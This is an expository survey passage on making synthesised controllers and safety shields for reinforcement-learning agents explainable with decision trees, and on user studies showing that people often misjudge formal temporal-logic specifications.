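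A compromise is to search only within parts of a large tree. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a tree from dtControl for a model with 1.5 million states and used dtPaynt to replace its subtrees one by one. In half an hour, this cut the number of tests from 236 to 22, with a loss of less than 1% of the optimal performance. A tree for a consensus protocol shrank less, from 841 tests to 452. *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea in a tool called dtNESt, which alternates between learning trees and shrinking parts of them.

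### Results on 38 models

Kinská and colleagues compared their tool with three others on 38 models, most of which had between 40,000 and 500,000 states:

| Tool | Trees compared with the best from dtControl 2+ε |
|---|---|
| dtControl 2.0 | always larger, and more than 100 times larger on 12 models |
| dtNESt | never smaller, at least twice as large on 23 models, and more than ten times as large on 10 |
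| dtPaynt | solved only 15 models, with larger trees on 9 of them |

dtPaynt's larger trees are odd for a tool that aims for the smallest depth. Kinská and colleagues suspect a fault or an internal time limit.

The comparison favours the new tool in several ways. Its figures come from the best of 12 configurations. dtControl 2.0 cannot make use of an allowed loss, and dtNESt mostly crashed when given one, so both had to produce optimal trees. dtControl 2.0 also received controllers with entries for every state, including unreachable ones. For a model of processes that compete for a shared resource, Kinská and colleagues report 171,373 nodes for dtControl 2.0. Andriushchenko and colleagues had first removed the unreachable states and those with only one action, and their dtControl tree had 1,258 tests, or about 2,500 nodes. Nearly all of the larger tree therefore covered states that are unreachable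 or have only one action.

Kinská and colleagues consider a tree explainable if it has at most 15 nodes, a limit they did not test on readers. Their tool found such a tree for 15 models with ε = 0, for 28 with ε = 0.000001, and for 30 with ε = 0.01. The first increase is partly because, with ε = 0, the tool failed on ten models where Storm's results were not accurate enough. The second increase is small, so most of these models did not need a large ε to meet the limit. Other models still had large trees with ε = 0.01. The best tree for minimising the number of steps in a consensus protocol had 435 nodes.

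With ε = 0.01, a single node was enough for 18 of the 38 models. Such a controller always takes the same action, or a random one if that action is unavailable. Kinská and colleagues describe this as previously unobserved, but Andriushchenko and colleagues had already reported optimal single-node trees for two large models, including the one with competing processes.

Such a tree can be informative. In one of the models, processes in a network pass tokens around until only one token is left. dtControl 2.0 produced a tree of 1,317 nodes for deciding which process should act next. But the network reaches its goal with probability 1 whatever the order, so the choice does not matter, and a reader could not see this from the long tree. The removal step left no states in four of the models, including this one, even with ε = 0. These results are better evidence about the models than about how far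 a controller with difficult decisions can shrink.

### What a safety engineer would miss

Unlike an exact tree, which describes the controller it came from, the robot's five-node tree is a new controller that goes up in places where the original goes right. The short tree shows an engineer exactly what the robot will do, provided the robot runs that tree. If it still runs the original table, an engineer relying on the tree would be wrong about some of the cells near obstacles. Kinská and colleagues speak of "distilling the essence of the controller", which could easily lead readers to use the tree as a summary of the original controller.

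Even when the robot runs the short tree, the tree does not always show the whole behaviour. If a leaf names an unavailable action, the controller picks an available one at random, so a reader also needs to know which actions are available in each state. Users can switch off the simplifications that rely on random choices, but the trees may then be larger.

The tool shrinks the tree most by leaving out rare situations, which may be the ones a safety engineer most wants to see. In another model, two stations share a communication line and must send their messages as quickly as possible. Raising ε from 0.000001 to 0.01 reduces the tree from five nodes to three and removes the instruction for what to do after a collision on the line. The average delay hardly changes, but an engineer can no longer learn from the tree how the system handles collisions.

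For serious accidents, a fixed ε can be far too large. Suppose an aircraft without a collision avoidance system has a near collision on one flight in 10,000. If the only goal is to avoid near collisions, a single-node tree that never gives an advisory is ε-optimal for ε = 0.001, because its probability of a near collision is at most 0.0001 above the optimum. ε has to be well below the risk that the controller is supposed to reduce. The tool accepts very small values, but its failures with ε = 0 suggest that numerical accuracy could become a problem for risks of one in a billion.

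The guarantee also covers only the chance of success from the initial state. If the robot reaches a particular cell on one mission in a thousand, a tree that always fails there lowers the overall chance of success by only 0.001 and can still pass the check. For the low-stakes states that the tool removes, the loss is at most ε even when measured from those states. Pruning and early stopping have no such bound, and the finished tree does not show which of its simplifications do. The tree still gives an action for a robot placed in the column x = 0, although the guarantee does not cover missions that start there. The small water tank's controller, by contrast, is safe from every level in its winning region.

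Kinská and colleagues still have good arguments for accepting a small loss. Most synthesis methods that can handle large models produce controllers that are only ε-optimal, so the original table is often not exactly optimal either. Many states are so unlikely that a poor choice there barely affects the outcome, and an engineer who has to read about all of them may miss the main strategy. The user sets the permitted loss and Storm checks the result, whereas an earlier method that learned only from frequently visited states sometimes exceeded the permitted loss.

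These arguments are strongest for understanding what a controller usually does, and for systems where failure does little harm. For a safety review, it makes sense to start with ε = 0, since the hillside robot's 21-node tree is much shorter than the original and loses nothing. An engineer could then raise ε step by step and see which branches disappear. Kinská and colleagues do not propose this procedure, but their two trees for the shared line show how it could work, since comparing them immediately draws attention to the collisions.

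## Shields for learning agents, explained in three levels

Kinská and colleagues' trees are short partly because their tool picks one action per state and may ignore rare situations. A shield can hardly use either shortcut, because it has to leave another agent as many choices as safety permits, and the rare situations are when it intervenes. Rieder and colleagues therefore keep the whole shield and divide its explanation into three smaller trees, which show an operator how serious the situation is, which actions are allowed, and what could happen after a blocked action.

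### From traffic lights to learning agents

Shields began as an addition to hardware that is too complex to verify. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, use the example of traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The software that controls the lights may take account of sensors, neighbouring crossings and even the weather, but only a few of its properties are critical. Both roads must never have a green light at once, and both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The shield checks each output and changes it only if it violates one of these properties. Let p mean that an emergency vehicle is approaching, and h and f that the highway and the farm road have a green light. The corrected lights are then

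h′ = ¬p ∧ h

f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f

This shield is easy to read, and Bloem and colleagues suggest that certifiers could examine it instead of the complicated software. But even these two formulas contain an arbitrary choice. If both lights are green, the shield turns the farm road's light red, although the specification would equally allow it to turn the highway's light red instead.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a balance between trying new actions and using the best ones known so far. Trying new actions can cause accidents, so Alshiekh and colleagues added a shield to the learning process. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. It does not depend on how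 the agent learns and needs only a coarse model of what matters for safety. A model used to keep a car from driving over a cliff, for example, can leave out the passengers' destination.

These early shields rule out violations altogether. When chance plays a part, that may be impossible, or it may leave the agent with hardly any actions. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore accept some risk. Their shield compares each action with the safest one available, and allows action a in state s if

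δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows everything. At δ = 0.5 an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. The shield then allows a risk of 0.8 where the safest action has a risk of 0.4, but blocks a risk of 0.001 where another action has none.

### Risk, threshold and four classes of states

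Rieder and colleagues use a fixed threshold instead, which is easier to explain to an operator. As in the water tank example, the risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then always acts as safely as possible. An action is safe if its risk is at most the threshold t, which the user chooses. Each state then belongs to one of four classes:

| Class | Definition | What the shield allows |
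|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action has a risk of at most t. | all actions |
| Critical | Some actions have a risk of at most t, others a higher one. | the actions with a risk of at most t |
| Dangerous | No violation has happened yet, but every action has a risk above t. | only the action with the lowest risk |
| Unsafe | The state violates the specification. | nothing |

A level counts as "safe" if no action's risk exceeds the threshold t, even if some risk remains. In the small water tank, where a unit drains with probability 0.95, level 2 is safe because neither pump setting can cause a violation in the next step or force one later. At t = 0.01, the other three permitted levels are critical. Raising t to 0.1 makes level 3 safe as well, because running the pump there has a risk of 0.05.

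The original tank has no dangerous levels. But if the pump added 4 units instead of 2, running it at level 1 would make the tank overflow in the next step with probability 0.05, and leaving it off would let the tank run dry with probability 0.95. Both probabilities exceed 0.01, so level 1 would be dangerous. With a one-step lookahead, the shield would allow only running the pump.

### Why a single tree becomes so large

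A tree for a shield has to list every allowed action. In one of Rieder and colleagues' examples, a car on a highway can change lanes to the left or right, accelerate, brake or do nothing. As with the permissive tree for the water tank, the tree needs at least one leaf for each set of allowed actions that occurs, and five actions can form up to 31 non-empty sets.

Determinisation would shrink the tree, but the shield would then make all the agent's decisions for it. A compromise would be to block a little more than necessary. *Towards Responsible AI*, which calls the shield "a sort of black box" for its user, suggests decision trees that give the agent less freedom to make the shield easier to understand. Rieder and colleagues leave what the shield allows unchanged. They first sort the states into the four classes, so that the top tree needs only four labels, and use further trees for the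 sets of actions.

### Why the car may not keep its speed

In Rieder and colleagues' introductory example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an object at position 7. The operator wants to know why the vehicle is not allowed to keep its speed.

The first tree classifies the current state as critical because the distance to the object, 4 metres, is between 3 and 10, so the operator knows that the shield blocks at least one action and still allows at least one. The software learns this tree before the agent starts work, and the tree classifies every state in the model correctly.

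The second tree covers only the states in one leaf of the first tree, and its leaves contain sets of allowed actions. Here it shows that the vehicle may only brake, because the distance is below 5 metres. At a greater distance, it could also keep its speed. The operator thus learns what is allowed and what would have to be different for the blocked action to be allowed. A simpler shield, as suggested in *Towards Responsible AI*, could make the vehicle brake at every distance from 3 to 10 metres. This shield would not need the second tree, but the vehicle would have to brake earlier than necessary.

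The third tree shows what could happen if the vehicle kept its speed. Its branches are possible sequences of events, not tests. In this tree, the vehicle takes the safest available action at every step after the blocked one. Keeping its speed brings it to position 5, two metres from the object. From there, the distance falls to 0 within two steps even if the vehicle brakes. The state at position 5 is dangerous by the definitions above, because the vehicle has not yet collided but every action is too risky.

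When chance is involved, a single bad outcome is not enough to justify blocking an action, because an allowed action can also end badly. The software therefore collects the most probable sequences that end in a violation until their total probability exceeds the threshold. It finds them with a shortest-path algorithm, setting the length of each step to −log of its probability so that the most probable sequences become the shortest paths. It then merges sequences that begin the same way into one tree.

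Suppose that four sequences end in a violation, with probabilities 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, and that the threshold is 0.075. The first two add up to 0.07 and the third brings the total to 0.08, so the software stops and leaves out the fourth. Because the vehicle takes the safest actions after the blocked one, no other choice of later actions could bring the risk below 0.08. The tree is therefore a proof that the action's risk exceeds the threshold, provided that the model is right.

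Rieder and colleagues intend the second and third trees for use while the agent is running. On a laptop, learning a second-level tree for the highway took 1.3 to 3.6 seconds on average, depending on the scenario. A car at 25 metres per second travels 32 to 90 metres in that time. But each second-level tree depends only on a leaf of the first tree, so the software could compute them all in advance. The third tree depends on the exact state and the blocked action, so it is probably more useful for investigating a decision afterwards.

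### Slipping on a frozen lake

The first experiments use Frozen Lake, a standard test for reinforcement learning. An agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. It can move north, south, east or west, but slips in a different direction with probability 0.05. The threshold is 0.075, and the shield covers the whole future instead of a fixed number of steps.

To keep the trees small, Rieder and colleagues supplied tests on the distance to the nearest hole, both overall and in each direction. With these tests, the first tree concisely describes where the shield has to intervene. The second tree for dangerous states sends the agent east if the nearest hole on that side is far enough away, and otherwise to the nearest safe state.

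The third tree explains why the agent may not move north at position (6, 7). The sequences it shows end in a hole with a total probability of 0.08, which is above the threshold of 0.075. The actual risk of moving north may be higher, because the software stops adding sequences once the total passes the threshold, but an operator could easily take 0.08 for the full risk. The decision also depends on the threshold the user chooses. At 0.1, the sequences in this tree would no longer justify blocking the move.

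To test larger lakes, Rieder and colleagues generated ten random grids of each size from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50, with holes in about 15% of the cells. The trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the lookup tables. Their size depended heavily on the density of holes. With about 4% holes, all the trees stayed small even on the largest grids, but with 20% they grew. A cell surrounded by several holes is often dangerous rather than critical, and the tree needs more tests to tell the two apart. An operator is also most likely to need a short explanation in these crowded areas.

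### How much shorter the explanations are

In the highway scenarios, the car has to stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles. In the taxiing scenarios, an aircraft must not stray more than 0.8 metres from the centreline or turn too far from it. The threshold is 0 in both cases, so the shield accepts no risk at all. The table gives the number of entries in the lookup table and the number of nodes in each tree:

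| Scenario | Lookup table | Single tree | First level | Second level, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

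The paper gives both taxiing rows the same label, but the second is presumably the slippery version, which its appendix also discusses second.

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the lookup table with a single tree, which is 418 times smaller in the hardest highway scenario. In that scenario, an operator who reads the first-level tree and an average second-level tree looks at about 102 nodes instead of the single tree's 555. In three of the six scenarios, the two trees together have more nodes than the single tree (10 instead of 7, 19.5 instead of 18, and 38 instead of 37).

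The averages also hide large differences. With two lanes and variable speed, one second-level tree has 81 nodes and the others are small. An operator whose question leads to that tree has to read 90 nodes in total, not many fewer than the 113 in the single tree.

A designer who wants to check the whole shield gains even less. The second-level trees average 33 nodes and one has 81, so there must be at least three of them, with at least 99 nodes in total. Including the first level, the designer has to read at least 108 nodes, compared with 113 in the single tree. In the hardest scenario, the first tree has 29 leaves. If 12 of them need a second-level tree of average size, the complete explanation is larger than the single tree. The hierarchy therefore mainly helps someone who asks about one situation.

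Even for an operator, the node counts may exaggerate the difference, since he or she would read only one path through the single tree. The hierarchy adds a sensible order, with the seriousness of the situation first and the details only on request.

Some figures differ between the main text and the appendix of Rieder and colleagues' paper. For the hardest scenario, the main text gives 57 nodes for the first tree and an average of 45.1 for the second level, while the appendix gives slightly below 70 and an average of 36. The two levels' combined total is roughly the same either way, so the comparison with the single tree does not change.

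A designer could quickly see from the first-level trees for taxiing how much slipping reduces the safety margin. When steering is reliable, the aircraft is safe at heading errors of up to 12 degrees if it is far enough from its sideways limit. On slippery ground, where steering by 5 degrees sometimes turns the aircraft by 10, the corresponding figure is 7 degrees. The exact figures mean little because the heading changes only in steps of 5 degrees. The real boundary lies somewhere between 10 and 15 degrees with reliable steering and between 5 and 10 on slippery ground, and the learning algorithm happened to put its tests at 12 and 7.

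### Tests that people have to supply

The small first-level trees depend heavily on tests that Rieder and colleagues designed by hand. On the highway, one of them uses the distance that would remain if the car accelerated:

d₁ − (v_e + Δv − v₁) − 20

Here d₁ is the distance to the vehicle in the right lane, v_e and v₁ are the speeds of the car and that vehicle, Δv is the gain in speed, and 20 is the required safety distance. If the car is in the other lane, the formula does not apply and the value is set to 100. As with the braking distance of the cruise controller, a test derived by hand from the laws of motion replaces many comparisons of single variables.

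In the hardest scenario, these tests were not enough. The car can sometimes avoid a collision by moving to the right-hand lane and braking there, or by switching back to the middle lane in time. Rieder and colleagues report that a test for these special cases would make the tree drastically smaller but requires more detailed knowledge of the situation. They would like software to find such tests automatically. Jüngermann and colleagues' method already found a useful formula for the cruise controller by itself, but the highway's special cases involve a sequence of manoeuvres and are probably harder to find.

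Rieder and colleagues measure explainability only by the number of nodes, which doesn't account for how hard it is to understand a test like the one above. Chakraborty and colleagues propose that the elements of an explanation should fit in a person's working memory and relate to the system's real states. The test for accelerating clearly relates to real states, but it combines a distance, two speeds, a change of speed, a constant and a condition about lanes. A reader who forgets any of these can misread the tree.

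A missing action does not always indicate danger. The highway car can drive only at speeds between 20 and 29 metres per second. A second-level tree omits "accelerate" from the allowed actions when the car is already at its top speed or when accelerating would cause a collision. An operator has to look at the tests on the path to tell which reason applies.

Rieder and colleagues leave a user study to future work, so it is unknown whether operators understand the three trees better than a single large one. They also want to investigate whether generative AI could put the explanations into words for non-specialists. That might help with formulas like the one above, but while the trees are exact for the model, a generated text could introduce errors that the reader wouldn't notice.

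The trees' accuracy also depends on the model's. In the hardest highway scenario, the car crashed a few times during training despite the shield and a threshold of 0, because the model did not match the simulated highway exactly. A first-level tree derived from that model can label a state safe shortly before a crash. The third tree relies on the same predictions, but it shows the predicted events one by one, so someone who knows how cars behave could notice that one of them is wrong.

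### What "allowed" does not promise

An explanation of a shield can be faithful and still give an operator a false sense of security. Suppose the risk threshold for the water tank is 0.1 and the agent runs the pump whenever the water is at level 3. Each run has a 0.05 risk of overflow, so the shield permits it. After ten runs, the probability that the tank has overflowed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, because the shield checks each action separately and does not limit the total risk.

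In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) looked for shields that limit the overall probability of disaster, and proved that none can be both safe and maximally permissive. Their proof uses a small example. An agent first enters one of two rooms, each with probability 0.5. Each room has one harmless action and one that certainly ends in disaster, and the overall probability of disaster may be at most 0.5.

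An agent that takes the disastrous action in only one of the two rooms stays within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to end in disaster. A shield has information only about the room the agent is in, not about what the agent would have done in the other. If the shield allows the action in both rooms, the limit can be broken, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that would have stayed within the limit. This conflict does not arise for shields that rule out every violation.

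Heck and colleagues therefore construct shields that weaken one guarantee or the other. Their optimistic shield tracks the risk the agent has already taken and allows only the safest actions once the total exceeds the limit. It blocked few actions in the experiments, but its guarantee of safety is limited. A saturated shield is safe and allows as much as possible without breaking the limit. In the example, it would permit the disastrous action in one room and block it in the other.

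Optimistic and saturated shields would both be harder to explain than Rieder and colleagues' shield. An optimistic shield may block an action because of a risk the agent took much earlier, which a tree that tests only the current state cannot capture. A saturated shield might block an action in only one of two identical rooms. If an operator asked why, the only answer would be that the shield had to block it somewhere, much as the bus arbiter had to serve one of the processes first.

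*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court and colleagues, 2025) achieves a strict overall guarantee by adding information to the state. In principle, a decision tree could test this information like any other variable, but the operator would have to understand a variable that does not correspond to anything visible in the system's surroundings.

### Saving memory with Uppaal Coshy

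The highway and the frozen lake have a finite number of states. For systems that move continuously, *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides the possible states into a fine grid and computes the allowed actions for each cell. The main example is a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion by hitting it from time to time. The hit works only if the ball is at least four metres above the ground.

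The shield for the ball has 1,430,000 cells. Many neighbouring cells allow the same actions, so the tool merges them into boxes. It starts with a single cell and extends it in one direction after another. The box may contain only cells with the same allowed actions and may not overlap a finished box. It also may not split a neighbouring box in two, because that could increase the total number of boxes. Finally, the tool turns the boxes into a decision tree that allows exactly the same actions as the original grid.

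| System | Cells | Boxes after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 |

A tree with thousands of leaves works well for fitting the shield into the memory of a small device, which is the aim, but as an explanation it has the same problem as the compressed tables for drones. A better choice of variables helps more than merging. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its speed and mechanical energy instead of its speed and height, a grid of 1,300 cells was enough, and merging reduced it to 79 boxes. They made this change to save computing time, but it probably also makes the shield easier to understand, because an engineer would use energy to explain whether the ball will keep bouncing.

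The tree does not explain some of the tool's decisions. The user has to limit the range of speeds and heights, and can choose whether leaving this range counts as safe or unsafe. If it counts as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting the ball when it is too fast. The shield does this because of a boundary in the model, like the cruise controller that braked at the edge of its sensor's range, and not to keep the ball in motion. Brorholt and colleagues found pictures of the shields helpful during development, and write that an explanation of why a state is unsafe would help users correct their models. A tree of consequences like Rieder and colleagues' third level could provide that explanation, but nobody has yet added one to the tool.

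The guarantee is weaker than for the frozen lake because the tool uses simulation to find which cells the system can reach next, and it may miss some. In 10,000 test runs with the ball, an agent trained under the shield caused no violation, which puts the probability of a violation below about 0.05% with 99% confidence.

### Easier tools and shifting shields

Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that few reinforcement learning researchers use shields, mainly because shielding has required expertise in formal methods and a good deal of programming. Their library, TempestPy, computes a shield from a model and a specification and connects it to common learning software with a few lines of code. For a collection of grid worlds, it also generates the model automatically. But it can handle only small numbers of states, because it has to list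 them all.

The generated models are readable, with names such as "AgentLava" for an agent that has stepped into lava. Pranger and Könighofer present this as a way for users to learn how such models work. But they also point out that users need not write or inspect the model, and many presumably won't. In these grid worlds the risk is small, since the software derives the model from the same description as the environment. For a real machine, somebody still has to write the model, and an easy tool makes it more likely that the person using the shield has never read the model. The library stores the risk of every action in every state, which is most of what the three-level explanations need, but Pranger and Könighofer do not describe any explanations for its users.

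Often nobody knows the probabilities in the model. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start with a model that records only what can happen, estimate the probabilities while the agent is learning, and recompute the shield every 1,000 rounds of training. Most versions of their method use a range for each probability instead of a single value. Suppose the risk of an action is between 10% and 30%, and the threshold is 20%. A robust shield uses the worst case, 30%, and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the best case, 10%, and allows it.

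In most test environments, the adaptive shield led to about as few violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. However, the agent's performance sometimes dropped after a shield update because it had to adapt to a different set of allowed actions. Assuming the worst did not always make behaviour safer. In a simulation of two aircraft, the robust shield kept the agent on a familiar but mediocre route because alternatives it had hardly tried looked more dangerous. The final behaviour was unsafe in about 8% of runs, above the 5% threshold. Here the shield mostly had to fall back on the least risky actions because no action met the threshold.

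The number of steps the shield looks ahead can matter as much as the probabilities. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent ended up in an unsafe state in 40.1% of runs. When it looked ahead 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road and never ended up in an unsafe state. An operator who reads that a state is safe therefore also needs to know how many steps that claim covers.

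Explanations are harder to rely on when the shield changes. Before the first update, a robust shield classifies nearly every action as too risky, so Rieder and colleagues' first tree would label almost every state dangerous. After an update, the same state may be labelled safe, even though the agent's surroundings have not changed. Learning new trees takes only seconds, but operators would have to notice that an explanation they remember no longer applies.

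A shield may block an action either because the agent has tried it often enough to establish that it is risky, or because the agent has tried it so rarely that the risk estimate is still very uncertain. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues note that the shield cannot distinguish these cases, and they let the agent occasionally try blocked actions to learn more about them. An operator would want to know which case applies, because further testing could show that a rarely tried action is safe but would only confirm the danger of a risky one. The range of the estimate shows the difference. A risk between 25% and 30% is above the 20% threshold even in the best case, whereas a risk between 1% and 60% mainly shows that there is too little data. A third-level tree could display both ends of the range next to each sequence of events, which would also show the operator which steps to test first.

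## Whether people can check a formal specification by reading it

Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested their explanations on operators, and the work on shorter trees counted nodes instead of testing readers. Other researchers have tested whether people understand formal specifications, which the guarantee of every synthesised controller depends on. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether short specifications would guarantee that a robot wins a game. The participants were right only 45% of the time, while guessing would have given 33%.

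### A game of capture the flag

In the game, a blue team must fetch a flag on a grid and bring it home without running into red players, who never move. The specifications limit where blue may be and when. They use signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numbers and time windows to the operators used in the water tank and bus arbiter specifications. F[0,10] means "at some step from 0 to 10", and G[0,10] means "at every step from 0 to 10".

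Most participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and the team also invited formal methods researchers by email. Participants learned the rules and the notation, answered practice questions with feedback, and then judged 30 cases out of a pool of 60. They saw each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree, and chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
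- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

A made-up case shows what this involves. The grid has five columns (x from 0 to 4) and three rows (y from 0 to 2). Blue starts at x = 0, y = 0, its home is the column x = 0, and the flag is at x = 4, y = 0. A red player stands in between, at x = 2, y = 0. At each step, blue moves one cell up, down, left or right, or waits. It loses if it enters the red player's cell. The specification is

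F[0,10](x = 4 ∧ y = 0) ∧ F[11,20](x = 0) ∧ G[0,10](x ≠ 2 ∨ y ≠ 0)

As a decision tree, it looks like this:

```
at the flag at some step from 0 to 10?
├─ no:  plan not allowed
└─ yes: in the home column at some step from 11 to 20?
        ├─ no:  plan not allowed
        └─ yes: outside the red player's cell at every step from 0 to 10?
                ├─ no:  plan not allowed
                └─ yes: plan allowed
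```

The specification requires blue to reach the flag, return home and avoid the red player. Checking one plan against it takes at most three tests, but to check the specification itself, the reader has to look for any plan that passes all three and still loses. With five options at each of 20 steps, there are up to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences of moves to consider.

In one such plan, Blue goes round the red player through the middle row, reaches the flag at step 6 and waits there until step 10. Then it walks straight home and enters the red player's cell at step 12. The tree allows this because the ban on that cell ends at step 10, so the right answer is that some plan loses.

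If the ban lasted until step 20, the specification would be valid. If blue instead had to reach the flag by step 5, no plan could satisfy the specification, because the direct route is forbidden and the detour takes six steps. Changing one number therefore changes the right answer, even though the tree still has the same shape and seven nodes.

### Approving bad specifications

On average, participants judged 13.6 of their 30 cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 6.1. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have judged about 15 correctly, more than the average participant.

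Participants did much better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. When a specification allowed blue to lose, they gave more wrong answers than right ones. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the made-up case, a winning plan is easy to find, but finding it doesn't reveal the losing one.

The format made no significant difference to how well participants judged the specifications. They preferred the English text but were no better at judging it, so unfamiliar symbols cannot have been the only problem. Opinions varied most about the tree, which some participants found the hardest format and others the easiest.

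People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants in this group were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly less confident when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. Thirteen people is a small sample, but the result is still a concern for certification, which often relies on an expert's judgement.

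Siu told MIT News (2023) that formal methods might make systems interpretable in some abstract sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation". None of the specifications in the study was longer than a paragraph, and those of real systems are much longer.

Siu and colleagues also examined how other researchers had supported the claim that formal specifications are interpretable. They searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined "temporal logic" with words such as "interpretable" and found 38, of which 25 made this claim. Three of these cited social science research in support, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

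### Common misreadings of temporal logic

The participants in the capture-the-flag experiment had to understand each formula and then think through its consequences, and their wrong answers could have come from either step. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied only the understanding of formulas, using linear temporal logic, the logic of the tank's and the arbiter's specifications. The idea for the study came from a research talk on robot planning, in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic and hardly anyone seemed to notice.

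They tested students in two runs of a university course on applied logic, and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was thus much harder than reading them, and an engineer who uses a synthesis tool has to write them. Many of the errors followed a few patterns:

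| Formula | Common misreading | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x U y ("x until y") | x holds until y does, but y may never hold. | y must hold eventually. |
| Red → XXX Red | Whenever the red light is on, it is on again three steps later. | This applies only if the light is on at the very first step. |
| G(Red → (X ¬Red ∧ XX Red)) | The red light blinks forever. | The light blinks once it has come on, but it may never come on. |

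Half of the students in 2021 and nine of the eleven in 2022 misread "until" in this way. A reader who made this mistake would miss the flaw in the bus arbiter's weakened specification, which used the "weak until" operator and so allowed process 1 to wait forever.

The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out an "always" operator (G). Without the G at the start, the hot-water tank's rule about closing the valve would apply only in the first seconds of operation. A synthesis tool would still accept the formula, and the resulting controller could wear out the valve.

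People did better when they had to decide whether a given sequence of events satisfies a formula. Among the students in 2021, 64 of 513 of these answers (about 12%) showed a misconception. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that both groups of students had more trouble with sequences that violated the formula, a sign of the bias seen in their own experiment.

### Making people work through examples

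If single sequences are easier, working through some might help people judge a whole specification. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested this with 55 participants. It used a similar game with only two possible answers, valid and invalid. One group just read the specifications. Participants in two other groups also had to draw paths on the grid that obeyed the specification, either three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

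| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with automatic checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. Drawing paths took about twice as long for little or no gain.

One reason may be that a single losing path shows that a specification is bad, but three winning paths do not show that it is good. Without automatic checks, 34% of the paths people drew broke the specification. When a specification was bad, people who rightly rejected it were less likely to have drawn a path that obeyed it than people who wrongly approved it. Some of the correct rejections must therefore have rested on a path that the specification ruled out.

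Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference between valid and invalid specifications. The evidence that people tend to approve specifications is therefore weaker than the evidence that they judge them inaccurately, and the tendency may depend on how the question is asked.

One participant's good strategy was to imagine the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, much as synthesis assumes the surroundings will behave in the worst possible way. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether people trained to look for loopholes, such as lawyers or forensic accountants, do better than formal methods experts. They also suggest software could generate borderline cases for people to judge.

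### What the experiments imply for controllers

Neither experiment predicts how well engineers would do at work. Most participants were new to the logic, they had one session to learn an invented game, and a wrong answer cost them at most a few dollars. They also could not know how often the specifications were faulty, whereas engineers usually have some idea.

The wording of the specifications may matter even more. Hurley and colleagues deliberately described everything by grid coordinates, because a rule such as "always stay more than two cells away from the red player" would have made the task trivial. In the made-up case, too, a reader must first work out that x = 2, y = 0 is the red player's cell. Engineers can often choose more meaningful quantities, such as the braking distance in the cruise controller or the energy of the bouncing ball. The experiments show that a precise meaning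 is not enough to make a specification understandable, but people might still understand a well-worded one.

An operator's question also differs from the one in both experiments. It concerns a single decision, so answering it means following only one path through a tree. Greenman and colleagues' results for single sequences suggest that people are better at such questions, although nobody in these studies read a controller. The trees in the capture-the-flag experiment classified plans as allowed or forbidden, while a controller's tree gives an action for each state.

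A designer or certifier has to judge whether the specification permits something nobody wants. This is more like the task in the experiments, which the participants did badly. Designers and certifiers may be even more inclined to approve a specification if they know that the controller is correct by construction.

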